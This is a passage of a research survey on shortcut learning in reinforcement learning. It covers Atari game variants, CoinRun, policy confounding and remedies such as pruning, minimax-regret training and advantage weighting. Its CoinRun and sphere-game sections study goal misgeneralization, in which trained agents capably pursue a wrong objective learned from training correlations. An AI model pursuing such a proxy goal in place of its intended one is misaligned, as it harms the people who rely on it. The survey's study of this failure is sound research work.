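For 15 of the games, the researchers also recruited people online to play the original and one variation. The number of participants is also inconsistent in the paper, at 128 in the description of the method and 134 in the results. The appendix supports 128. According to it, 160 people completed the study, and 128 remained after the researchers removed those who had stopped playing or had technical problems. Each person practiced one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variation for 15.

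People did better on the variation in 13 of the 15 games, but the deep agents mostly did much worse. In Freeway with all the cars stopped, people's average rose from 18 crossings to 36, while DQN's fell from 27 to 0 and PPO's from 31 to about 8. In Space Invaders, moving the shields three pixels to the right cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 475, while people scored slightly higher.

IMPALA was the most robust of the deep methods, but it still lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games. Recalculating from the paper's tables gives the same count, although one of the ten, Bowling, is doubtful. IMPALA's score in Bowling rose from 45 to 62, which counts as a loss only because the random player beat IMPALA in both versions and improved by more, from 63 to 90. An earlier study gives the random score in normal Bowling as 23, so the baseline may be unreliable.

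### Does a lower score show a shortcut?

The research group states its general conclusion in the title of its TU Darmstadt summary page, *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts*. A trained network can fail on any unfamiliar input, whether or not it learned a shortcut, which is an obvious objection to this conclusion. The comparison with people shows that most of the variations are no harder than the original games. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clearest exception, people also did about 37% worse on the study's measure when the maze changed.

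The comparison does less to answer the objection about unfamiliar input. People already know that a boxer in red trunks is still a boxer, but a network trained on one game does not. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes with the variation, while the agents' networks were fixed. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because everyone played the variation last, after about half an hour of practice, and no comparison group kept playing the original. In Pong, people lost badly before the change and slightly less badly after it, and their final score of −12 was not far above the −15 of PPO and DQN.

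In the game Boxing, PPO's score fell from 99 to −1 when Blüml and colleagues changed the color of the player's boxer to red. They also tested PPO agents that received a simplified image, in which every object is a plain shape on an empty background. These agents scored 96 with either color. The drop therefore came from how the first network processed the image, and is not evidence that its rule for punching was poor. Its dependence on a particular color could be called a shortcut or a failure on unfamiliar input, and the difference is largely one of wording.

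In other games, the variation removed a source of the agent's points. PPO scored 13,525 in the normal version of Kangaroo and 0 in a variation without the monkeys and falling coconuts. An agent that earned its points by punching monkeys would lose them however well it read the screen, so this drop doesn't show whether PPO relied on one input feature. Similarly, PPO's score fell from 16,186 to 933 in a variation of River Raid that changed what the agent's actions did, by preventing the player from firing except when an obstacle was unavoidable.

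Pong is the only one of the 17 games in which Blüml and colleagues identified a specific feature that can be used in place of the one the agent should use. They had a reason to suspect the opponent's paddle, a measured correlation that explains why relying on it would work, and a variation that breaks this correlation and changes little else. Unfamiliar images are an unlikely explanation for the failure, because a PPO agent that received no images also failed. It received only a list of the objects with their positions and sizes, and its score fell from 19 in normal Pong to −20 against the lazy opponent, even though it could get the ball's position from the list.

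Even in Pong, the evidence for single-feature reliance is incomplete. The tests changed the opponent's paddle but not the ball, so they show that the agents depended heavily on the paddle, not that the agents ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues claim only that their rule-based agent ignored the ball's position to some degree, and their example rules use the agent's distance from both the ball and the opponent. Settling this would require changing the ball's position while keeping the opponent's fixed, and counting how often the agent's move changed.

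### Deleting the opponent from the input

The agents with readable rules also offer a way to repair the fault. Delfosse and colleagues call them SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. A concept bottleneck is a stage in a model where all the information has to pass through quantities that people can understand, such as the position of a ball. A SCoBot has two of these stages, and it chooses its actions in four steps:

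1. An object extractor turns the picture into a list of objects. For Pong these are the ball, the two paddles and the displayed scores, each with properties such as its current and previous position, its size and its color.
2. A fixed set of functions computes relations from the list, such as the vertical distance between the ball and the agent's paddle, or the speed of the ball.
3. A small neural network, trained with PPO, learns to choose actions from these numbers.
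4. An algorithm then converts the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. One of the questions in Pong is whether the vertical distance between the two paddles exceeds 24 pixels.

Because every number has a known meaning, a person can remove one before training, which Delfosse and colleagues call pruning. For Pong, they deleted the opponent from the list of objects, so the functions could no longer use its position and the network had to learn to play from what was left. They also removed information irrelevant to the game, such as colors.

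The pruned agents scored 17.5 in normal Pong, compared with 17.2 for SCoBots that kept all the information. These scores are too close to tell apart, which helps explain why training had not corrected the reliance on the opponent's paddle. The pruned agents also played well when the opponent was invisible, as expected, since they had never received its position.

Delfosse and colleagues describe a second repair, which leaves the opponent in the input and changes the reward. Beginners rarely score, because a winning shot usually has to come off the edge of the paddle. A random player needs about 2,200 steps to win a point. An agent given an extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball made a winning shot about every 820 steps at the start of training. The extra reward also made the ball's position directly useful, and agents trained with it did not rely on the opponent.

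Both repairs require someone to know beforehand which feature is misleading. Pruning also requires an object extractor. Delfosse and colleagues assumed a trained extractor and gave the agents object information from an existing tool, so most of their results do not include the mistakes a real extractor would make.

### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

Extracting objects without deleting any of them does not reliably prevent the problem. Blüml and colleagues compared several PPO agents that received the same kind of information in different forms. Four used OCCAM, a method that finds the objects and blanks out the background, so the network receives an image showing only the objects. One version keeps the objects' original pixels, another replaces each object with a plain shape, a third gives each type of object its own shade, and a fourth puts each type in a separate image layer.

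Against the lazy opponent in Pong, these four agents scored 12, 12, 3 and 17, down from 18 or 19 in the normal game. The agent with the plain list of objects fell to −20. SCoBots scored 17, about the same as in the normal game. Pruning would explain this result. Delfosse and colleagues use the name SCoBots for the pruned agents unless they state otherwise, but the description of the agents in the later study doesn't mention pruning. All the OCCAM agents could locate the opponent, but most of their scores fell far less than that of the agent given a list. The form of the input can therefore affect which feature a policy depends on, although the study doesn't explain how. The OCCAM agents also trained for only 40 million frames, compared with 200 million for the ordinary PPO agents, so their robustness may partly reflect shorter training.

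In other games, agents that receive objects as input handled new colors well, because most of these inputs leave color out. They did much worse when the rules or the behavior of objects changed. In a version of Frostbite where the ice floes are lined up and do not move, the agent with the object list fell from 2,821 points to 60 and SCoBots fell from 1,931 to 70, while people improved from 1,373 to 7,540. In Freeway with stopped cars, the object-list agent fell from 31 crossings to none, but SCoBots improved from 30 to 41.

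SCoBots had the smallest losses overall, below 30% on 9 of the 15 games, but this is partly because their original scores were often lower. In Kangaroo, for example, they scored 0 in both versions. The large loss in Frostbite shows the limit of pruning as a repair. The researchers could delete the opponent's paddle in Pong because they knew it was the misleading feature. In Frostbite, the test showed that the agent failed when the ice stopped moving, but not which of its inputs was misleading, and an agent cannot play without information about the ice.

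## CoinRun: running right instead of finding the coin

In the video game CoinRun, an agent can always reach the coin by running to the right, so it can earn the full reward without learning to recognize the coin. Researchers know that "run right" and "go to the coin" coincide in training, and they can separate the two rules by moving the coin.

### The game and the test

The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters, lava and other obstacles. The only reward comes from reaching the coin at the far right end. A program generates the levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorizing one sequence of moves.

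In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps. They then tested the agents on new levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They sometimes picked up the coin because it was in their way.

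In a later study, *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report that an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with moved coins. A simple program that always moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from its skill at avoiding obstacles. The agent missed the coin in about 41% of levels, including levels where it died or got stuck. Koch and colleagues counted those failures separately from levels where the agent reached the end without the coin, but they give the rates only in a chart.

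Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten training runs. (A different group, whose first author is also named Shah, studied simplicity bias.) They also tested the original agents with an invisible coin. Although the coin is the only object that earns a reward, the agents earned almost the same reward as when they could see it, whereas hiding the opponent in Pong ruined the agent's play.

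Strictly speaking, the CoinRun agents rely on more than one feature, because they have to detect monsters and gaps to get past them, but where they go does not depend on the coin.

### Position against appearance

Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to run right rather than find the coin because running right is a simple rule in terms of actions. They looked for the same pattern in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

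In a second maze, the agent trained to reach a yellow gem that appeared in random places, so it could not rely on position. It then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It always went to the star, except when it occasionally got stuck in a corner, so it favored color over shape. Neither choice is correct, because the training had rewarded seeking yellow objects and seeking gems equally. The ambiguity can therefore arise between two visual features as well as between position and appearance. The experiment does not test whether the simplicity of the actions explains the other two results.

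An agent can also learn to pursue something that is only a step toward the reward. In a third environment, the agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so almost every key was worth collecting. When Koch and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key symbols in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it had.

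### Why the reward cannot decide

On every training level, a policy that goes to the coin makes the same moves as an equally skilled policy that goes to the right end, so both earn the same return. Training for longer on these levels therefore adds no evidence for one rule over the other. In the four-cue example, by contrast, the best policy earned slightly more than the policy that copied the strong cue.

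According to Shah and colleagues, when two settings of a network's parameters both score well in training, chance and inductive bias determine which one training reaches. Chance includes the network's random starting values. Inductive bias is the tendency of a network and its training method to arrive at some rules rather than others that fit the data equally well. Simplicity bias is one example. Koch and colleagues add that a network is more likely to learn a substitute objective if the substitute gives more frequent feedback than the true reward or is easier to predict, but they did not test these factors separately.

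Calling running right a mistake may seem unfair, because nothing in training indicated that the coin mattered and the end of the level did not. Koch and colleagues acknowledge this objection but answer that this ambiguity is what makes the problem hard, and that complex real tasks are likely to contain similar ambiguities. On this view, the training levels are at least as much at fault as the learner, since the agent has only those levels to learn from and lacks the designer's knowledge that the reward depends on the coin.

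### A wrong goal or a wrong feature?

Koch and colleagues describe the agent as pursuing the wrong objective, which a later version of their paper calls goal misgeneralization. By their definition, an agent misgeneralizes its goal when it earns little reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different objective. The definition excludes an agent that gets stuck or moves at random, because it has lost its capability.

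The distinction matters because a capable agent with a wrong objective can do more damage than an incapable one. Shah and colleagues give an example from a three-dimensional game in which an agent has to visit colored spheres in a hidden order. In training, a partner that knew the order often accompanied the agent, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a partner that used a wrong order, the agent still followed and did far worse than a random policy, even though its observations included its past rewards and so gave it the information to notice the mistake. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and lost much less reward.

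The same behavior can also be described as a shortcut, since the agent in the sphere game responds to its partner's position and the CoinRun agent moves in a fixed direction. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) treat goal misgeneralization and shortcut learning as similar ideas. They say that work on goal misgeneralization emphasizes shortcut reward functions, while other work emphasizes shortcut policies.

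The definitions of "goal" do not settle which description is better. Koch and colleagues say an agent has a goal if describing it that way helps predict what it does. Shah and colleagues likewise do not require the network to represent a goal internally. They apply the term to image classifiers too, and interpret one that labels any animal in snow a wolf as having the goal of detecting snow. If the term is this broad, almost any reliance on a wrong feature can count as a wrong goal, and the descriptions no longer conflict.

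In the later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues try a formal test in a gridworld, a simple environment of squares. The test compares whether a path is better explained by an agent trying to reach some square or by a "device" reacting only to the kind of square in front of it. It gave a path to the goal's former location a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, and a mostly random path a probability of 0.07. The researchers generated these paths with fixed rules, not trained networks. The test separates competent behavior from erratic behavior, but it cannot separate a wrong goal from reliance on a wrong feature, because a policy that reads its own position and heads for a fixed corner also counts as an agent.

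Describing the behavior as a goal adds something if it predicts what the agent will do when its usual moves no longer lead to the usual place. For CoinRun, the goal of reaching the end of the level and the habit of running right make different predictions:

| Change to the level | Goal: reach the end | Habit: run right |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can pass through the end wall | It stops at the wall or returns to it | It keeps going right |
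| The only route to the end first leads left | It takes the detour | It gets stuck |
| The level is a mirror image, with its end on the left | It goes left | It runs right |

Koch and colleagues ran the first of these tests. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. They also examined the critic, the part of a PPO agent that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it in 950 images. The critic had therefore learned to predict high reward at the end of the level, while the policy had learned to move right.

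This result favors the habit, although one could still describe the behavior as pursuing a goal of getting as far right as possible. A level with a detour would test that description better. The first maze is close to such a test, because its agent found the corner in new mazes, where the route can lead away from the corner for a while. A fixed direction does not explain that behavior well, so the wrong-goal description fits the maze agent better than the CoinRun agent. Neither result shows which parts of the image the policies use. Finding out would require changing features such as the walls and the background one at a time.

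### Changing the training levels

Both descriptions suggest training on some levels where the coin is not at the end as a remedy. Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin in a random place in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of levels. As this share rose, the agents ran past the coin to the end less often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues interpret these results as showing that 2% was enough to prevent the failure.

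This is a surprisingly small share. If an agent that runs right misses 41% of moved coins, as in the study by Armstrong and colleagues, then moving the coin in 2% of levels lowers its score by at most 0.02 × 0.41, or 0.8 points out of 100. This rough estimate combines figures from two studies. It is close to the one-point gain in the four-cue example, which was too weak to change the policy for most of training. A small incentive can apparently be enough to change the policy if the neglected feature is easy to learn.

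Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. Agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level could find coins anywhere. The training levels therefore only had to make running to the end a less reliable way to get the coin, and did not have to cover every position the agent would meet later.

In both experiments, the researchers knew to vary the coin's position. Shah and colleagues point out that it is hard to anticipate every relevant kind of variation before an agent is used. Many features of a training environment never change, and any of them could be part of the rule the agent learns.

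### Letting an adversary choose the levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a method that looks for the useful levels automatically. It uses regret, which is the difference between the best achievable return on a level and the return of the current policy. If V(π; ℓ) is the expected return of policy π on level ℓ, the regret is

$$G(\pi;\ell) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\ell) - V(\pi;\ell)$$

Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training adds an adversary that chooses the mix Λ to make the policy's average regret as large as possible, while the policy tries to make it small:

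$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}\;\mathbb{E}_{\ell\sim\Lambda}\left[G(\pi;\ell)\right]$$

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the two rules lead to different behavior in only 1% of levels. A policy that follows the wrong rule loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best could therefore end with this policy. The first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues uses this idea to show that ordinary training can produce the failure, though not that it usually will. If an adversary chose only those rare levels, the policy's average regret could be as high as 1.

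They prove in their second theorem that if training comes within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the policy is within ε of the best return on any mix of the available levels. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy with worst-case regret of at most ε therefore has an average regret of at most ε on any mix. The guarantee is weaker if the agent sees only part of the level. It also assumes that the reward is correct on the rare levels and that the adversary can find them.

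Choosing levels by high regret instead of low score avoids levels that no policy can solve. If a wall blocks every route to the cheese, all policies score zero, so an adversary looking for low scores could keep choosing that level and teach the policy nothing. An adversary looking for high regret would avoid it, because the regret on that level is also zero.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three gridworlds. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner of a maze. In the second, it was usually on a dish, so an agent could learn to seek the dish instead. The third was a version of the task with keys and chests. They varied the share of training levels that distinguished the intended rule from the shortcut, using values from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They tested the trained agents only on such levels.

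They compared ordinary training with two adversaries. The first, prioritized level replay, samples levels from the normal mix, estimates the policy's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest regret for further training. The second, ACCEL, also randomly edits the levels it has kept to produce similar ones. For the best achievable return on a level, each adversary used either the highest return the agent had ever earned there or the exact value from an algorithm that solved the level.

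Ordinary training worked only when separating levels made up about 10% of the training mix in the corner maze and the task with keys, but 1% was enough in the maze with the dish. In the corner maze, every version of minimax-regret training succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded with less. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three environments at every share above zero, including one level in 100,000. In most cases, the adversaries chose separating levels much more often than those levels occurred in the normal mix, as the theory predicts.

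The method failed when separating levels were too rare for the adversary to find. Prioritized level replay can only repeat levels it has already drawn, so it cannot help if the normal mix contains no separating levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one either. When the researchers allowed edits that could do this, ACCEL prevented the failure even when separating levels made up 0% of the normal mix.

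A second failure came from bad estimates of regret. In the task with keys, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it used the highest return so far to estimate the best achievable return. Chests are scarce on the separating levels, so an agent is unlikely to earn a high return there by chance. The estimates therefore stayed too low, and the adversary failed to select the levels where the policy had the most to learn. ACCEL's level editing made this worse by giving the adversary more ways to optimize for the wrong estimates. Calculating regret exactly avoids the problem, but it requires an algorithm that can already solve every level. This is feasible for small mazes but seldom for the tasks people want to train agents for.

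### A claim to have solved CoinRun

Armstrong and colleagues addressed a harder version of the problem, in which the agent can explore levels with moved coins but receives no reward there. They claimed to have solved it with ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. ACE builds on the idea of training several models that all fit the known data but rely on different features. It works in four steps:

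1. The agent trains on normal levels and learns which situations earn a reward.
2. It explores 50 levels with moved coins, mostly by moving right, and saves images from the first 50 steps of each.
3. ACE compares these images with the earlier ones and produces two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right end and one for getting the coin. A person looks at one picture for each and picks the right one.
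4. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen function in place of the real reward.

The resulting agent got the coin in 71.70% of 50,000 levels. Another version, which maximized the average of the two candidate functions without human help, got it in 65.42%. Armstrong and colleagues describe the first result as a more than fourfold improvement because they count only the margin over the program that always moved right. That margin was 3.63 percentage points for the standard agent and 16.20 for the new one.

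The agent still failed to get the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, so "solved" is too strong. The study has no comparison agent trained with the real reward on levels with moved coins, so it is unclear how much of the remaining failure comes from the difficulty of the levels. Some of the gain may come from extra practice on those levels, which the standard agent did not get.

Armstrong and his co-author Rebecca Gorman worked for Aligned AI, which had a commercial interest in the result. The paper describes ACE as proprietary and does not explain the algorithm in enough detail for others to reproduce it. The idea is still useful for tasks where nobody can supply rewards in new situations, because a person may find it easier to choose between two pictures than to predict which feature will fail. It works only if one of the candidate goals is the one the designer intended.

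## Correlations the agent creates by its own behaviour

A policy's actions affect what it observes next, so it partly determines its own training data, unlike a classifier trained on a fixed dataset. If an agent always reaches a place by the same route, being there becomes evidence of what happened on the way. A feature can then predict the right action only because the agent behaves the same way each time. In Pong, by contrast, the misleading correlation came from the opponent's program, and in CoinRun it came from the design of the levels.

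### A maze with a signal at the start

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) illustrates the problem with a small maze. The agent starts at the left end, where it sees a green or purple signal. The right end has a green goal and a purple goal. The agent receives a reward of +1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal, −1 for reaching the other goal, and −0.1 for every step. It always sees its own location but sees the signal only at the start. Its network also receives past observations, so it can remember the signal.

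Early in training the agent wanders, and it can be anywhere in the maze after either signal. To choose the right goal, it has to remember which signal it saw. Later it finds the shortest routes. There are several, and the agent may settle on an upper path after a green signal and a lower path after a purple one. The signal then becomes unnecessary in three steps:

1. At the start, the signal determines whether the agent moves up or down.
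2. From then on, the agent is on the upper path only if the signal was green, and on the lower path only if it was purple.
3. Going from the upper path to the green goal, or from the lower path to the purple goal, therefore earns 1 every time. Remembering the signal could not improve on this.

After the first move, a policy that uses only the agent's location earns as much reward as one that also uses the earlier signal. This is true only if the two paths do not overlap, because a shared cell would not show which signal the agent had seen.

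Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO in the maze without ice, then tested them with ice in the middle, which makes the agent slide from the upper path to the lower one or the reverse. An agent that saw green then ends up on the path it had always taken after purple. If it uses only its location, it goes to the purple goal and loses 1, though an agent that remembered the signal could still reach the green goal. The agents' average return fell sharply when they met the ice.

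### The definition of policy confounding

Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding. In statistics, a confounder is a common cause that makes two things vary together. Here the policy links the signal to all the agent's later locations.

Their definition starts from a state s, which is a list of variables. In the maze, these are the past locations, actions and signals. A representation Φ keeps some of the variables and drops the rest. Write z for the values it keeps at one step and z′ for the values it keeps at the next. The representation is confounded by a policy π if, for some z, z′ and action a, at least one of these inequalities holds:

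$$R^{\pi}(z, a) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(z), a)$$

$$\Pr{}^{\pi}(z' \mid z, a) \neq \Pr{}^{\pi}(z' \mid \mathrm{do}(z), a)$$

The left side of the first inequality is the reward for an action in the states that π visits and that share the same values of the variables in Φ. The term "do", from the study of causation, stands for an intervention that sets those variables to given values and considers every state with those values, including states the policy never visits. The first inequality means that the reward can change when the unvisited states are included. The second makes the same comparison for what happens next.

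Suppose Φ keeps only the agent's location. On its usual paths, the agent goes to the green goal only after a green signal, so arriving there always earns a reward of 1. If someone placed the agent at the green goal, the signal could have been either color, so the reward could be 1 or −1.

Suau and colleagues prove that if a policy needs fewer variables in the states it visits than the task needs in general, a representation with only those variables is confounded. Many policies therefore allow a confounded representation, including useless ones. An agent that never moves needs no variables to predict its reward. The theorem does not establish that a neural network will drop the extra variables, which has to be tested by experiment.

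### How the agents lost the signal

Suau and colleagues tested whether the agents ignored the signal by using counterfactual pairs, inputs that differ in only one feature. They took an agent's last ten observations, switched the remembered signal from green to purple, and measured how much the network's action probabilities changed.

Before training, the switch had almost no effect. After 10,000 steps, it had a large effect at the top right of the maze, near the goals. This effect had weakened by 30,000 steps and disappeared by 100,000. At the starting cell, the effect of the signal grew throughout training. The network had learned to use the remembered signal near the goals, then lost this ability as it continued training on the same task.

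This is better evidence than the fall in return, which might only show that ice disrupts a policy trained without it. Suau and colleagues also argue that the ice does not create new situations, because the agent could have moved between the paths in the original maze. They call the failure a lack of "out-of-trajectory" generalization, to distinguish it from failures in environments with new rewards or new rules.

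A policy that ignores the signal earns the same reward on the habitual paths as one that uses it, so the reward does not favor forgetting the signal. Suau and colleagues suggest that the network forgets it because the training data fills up with near-identical episodes in which the signal no longer matters.

### Old data, exploration and noise

Suau and colleagues ran the same experiment in two more gridworlds, with ten training runs for each method.

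| Gridworld | What the routine makes unnecessary | How the test breaks the routine |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | Remembering the signal | Ice moves the agent to the other path |
| Key2Door | Remembering whether it has picked up a key | The agent starts near the door, without the key |
| Diversion | Reading which row it is in | A road sign forces it from the top row to the bottom one |

In Diversion, the current observation contains everything the agent needs, so policy confounding does not require memory.

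They compared PPO with DQN. PPO is on-policy, meaning it learns only from episodes played by its current policy. DQN is off-policy, so it can also learn from old episodes, which it stores in a replay buffer. In all three gridworlds, PPO's return in the test rose and then fell as the agent committed to one route. DQN still performed optimally in both training and the test long after it had found the best route.

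In the Frozen T-Maze, DQN did well in the test with a replay buffer of 100,000 steps, but its performance declined with one of 10,000. A small buffer soon contains only episodes from recent, similar policies. The buffer's size also affected performance in the other two gridworlds.

More exploration could make up for a small buffer. In the original setup, DQN's share of random actions fell from 100% to zero over 20,000 steps. When Suau and colleagues kept it at 10% for the rest of training, DQN passed the test in the Frozen T-Maze even with the small buffer. For PPO, they changed the environment so that a random action replaced the agent's choice 20% of the time, and PPO's performance in the icy maze no longer declined. Random actions also helped in Diversion, but not in Key2Door.

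Figures in a later study, *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), suggest why Key2Door was different. In its slightly different version of the corridor, the agent has to go left for the key before going right to the door. An agent that takes the best action 90% of the time has the key on 99.9% of its visits to the last cell before the door. To get there without the key, it has to make at least four wrong moves. Random actions scattered through an episode rarely produce that sequence, so the agent hardly ever sees the situation it will face in the test.

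A more direct way to reach such situations is to change where episodes begin. *Explore-Go* (2024) proposes a separate exploration phase at the start of every training episode. A later version, *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024), ends this phase after a random number of steps and uses the state the agent has reached as its starting state. The method improved performance in some new environments but not in others, and it wastes training time if the exploration is inefficient.

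### Simulated robots that take over from each other

The three gridworlds are small and were built to produce the effect, and Suau and colleagues make no claim about how common it is in realistic tasks. They do cite earlier results that fit their theory. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) trained 160 agents to control four kinds of simulated robot. They let one agent control a robot for a while, then handed control to another that had trained separately. To make sure the robot was in a recoverable position, they used only runs in which the first agent had earned a high return.

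PPO agents controlling a humanoid robot failed 3.9% of the time when they started from positions they had reached themselves, and 81.6% of the time when they started from positions other PPO agents had reached. Each agent tended to balance by holding the upper body in a particular posture, which differed between agents. With a four-legged robot, which is easier to keep upright, PPO agents failed only 3.5% of the time after taking over from another PPO agent.

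Suau and colleagues interpret this as a simple form of policy confounding, in which the agent's actions become associated with postures that occur only under its own policy. The experiment shows that agents fail away from their usual states, but not which input features they rely on, so it does not establish this interpretation.

Old data also seems less protective in these results than it did in the gridworlds. On the humanoid states produced by PPO agents, the off-policy methods SAC and TD3 failed 48.8% and 77.8% of the time. Both methods normally learn from a replay buffer, yet TD3 did little better than PPO. Restarting training episodes from states the agent had visited earlier cut SAC's failure rate after a handover to less than a third in most settings.

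### The advantage function

Policy confounding may also depend on the number that multiplies each update. In REINFORCE, this is the return. Many policy-gradient methods use the advantage instead, which is the value of an action relative to the average for that state:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the expected return when the policy chooses the action. Subtracting V makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. Suau argues that the subtraction also weakens policy confounding.

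Suppose the network that estimates V uses only the variables in Φ. Its estimate is then an average over all the states that look the same to it, weighted by how often the policy visits them. Let P be the share of those visits in which the agent is in state s and takes action a, and let Q̃ be the average value of all the other combinations of state and action. The average V is then PQ + (1 − P)Q̃, and subtracting it from Q gives Suau's main theorem:

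$$A_\Phi(s,a) = (1-P)\,\big(Q(s,a) - \tilde{Q}\big)$$

The factor 1 − P shrinks the updates from common combinations and leaves those from rare ones almost at full size. Suau calculates the effect for the last cell before the door in Key2Door, with a representation that keeps only the location:

| Chance of taking the best action | Visits with the key | Advantage of going right with the key | Advantage of going right without it |
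|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The Q-value of going right is always 1 with the key and 0 without it. Training on Q-values therefore reinforces going right at full strength every time the agent arrives with the key, but doesn't update the policy when the agent tries the door without it. Training on advantages reinforces going right less as the agent succeeds more consistently, and strongly corrects the policy when the agent tries the door without the key.

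The difference between Q-values and advantages matters only because training uses limited samples. The calculations in the four-cue example followed the expected updates, so using advantages would not have changed them. But a small batch may contain only visits in which the agent has the key and goes right. Updates weighted by Q-values then push the network strongly toward going right in that cell, and nothing in the batch counters this for when the key is missing.

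Once the agent has a routine, the large correction for arriving without the key probably contributes little, because at 90% this mistake happens on about one visit in a thousand or fewer. The small updates from routine successes may matter more, since they leave intact what the network learned earlier about the key.

Suau tested the idea with REINFORCE and PPO in the same three gridworlds, again with ten runs each. Agents trained on advantages and agents trained on Q-values both did well in training, but only those trained on advantages also did well in the tests. Suau also changed one input at a time and found a matching difference. In the Frozen T-Maze, agents trained on advantages used the signal throughout the maze, while agents trained on Q-values ended up ignoring it almost everywhere except at the start.

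The maze results also fit a somewhat different explanation. The agents trained on advantages kept using many different routes, so their location never became a reliable guide to the signal. Training on advantages would then have prevented the correlation from forming, so the agents would not have had to resist it. This explanation is less convincing for Key2Door, which has only one shortest route.

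The PPO agents in *Bad Habits* used advantages and still failed, which the theory has to explain. Suau attributes their failure to a common step in PPO programs that rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size. If most of the advantages in a batch are tiny, rescaling makes them large and removes the effect. In Key2Door, PPO agents trained with rescaling did badly in the test, while those trained without it did well. Larger batches also helped agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion, as the theory predicts, but had little effect in the Frozen T-Maze.

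Suau's theorem assumes that Q comes at least partly from returns the agent received, so that it reflects the full state. If a network estimates Q and ignores the same variables as V, the theorem no longer holds in this form. The experiments cover only three gridworlds designed to show the problem. Suau draws no conclusion about more complex tasks and does not claim that advantages guarantee a policy that uses the right features.

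### The clock in Sonic

In the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, the character runs through a level from left to right while a clock counts in the corner of the screen. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels, rewarding them for moving right, and tested them on 11 new ones. Saliency maps highlighted the clock and background objects such as clouds.

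The Pong agents showed that a saliency map cannot reveal how a network uses the highlighted features. Song and colleagues therefore trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, which includes the clock, and it reached the training target of 5,000 points. The scoreboard contained enough information to do well on the training levels, but this does not prove that agents that saw the whole screen depended on it.

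They then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. The average score on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between training runs was 40, so the gains are probably real, but they are small compared with the remaining gap to the training score. The agents could still see the background, which also indicates progress because it moves as the character advances.

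Song and colleagues call this problem observational overfitting: the agent relies on parts of the observation that are irrelevant to how the environment works. They model an observation in level θ as

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big)$$

where s is the true state, f gives the features that mean the same in every level, g<sub>θ</sub> gives features that change from level to level, and h combines the two. In a simple control problem with a single training level, they show that a policy can divide its reliance between f and g<sub>θ</sub> in any proportion and perform equally well. Only the part that uses f works in a new level.

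The type of network affected how easily agents could exploit g<sub>θ</sub>. When Song and colleagues hid f in a control problem, a standard image network could learn 30 levels but not 50. An IMPALA-style network learned two levels but not five, and a larger version could not learn even two. This may help explain IMPALA's robustness in Pong, although its training algorithm could also be the reason.

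Suau and colleagues classify the Sonic result as policy confounding, and their definition fits in the case of the clock. In their worked example, an agent in a gridworld sees its location and the time. If it always starts in the same cell and repeats the same moves, its location can be inferred from the time, so it can choose every action from the clock. This inference fails if the agent moves at random, so the agent's routine creates the correlation, as it does in the maze with the signal. Unlike the maze agent, which stops using a variable the task requires, the Sonic agent starts using one the task does not require.

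The background is a weaker example of policy confounding, although Suau and colleagues include it too. A cloud above a certain gap identifies that gap whatever path the agent took to it. This correlation fails in a new level because the scenery is different, not because the agent has left its usual path. In the model of Song and colleagues, g<sub>θ</sub> also depends only on the state and the level, so their experiments with this model do not test policy confounding.

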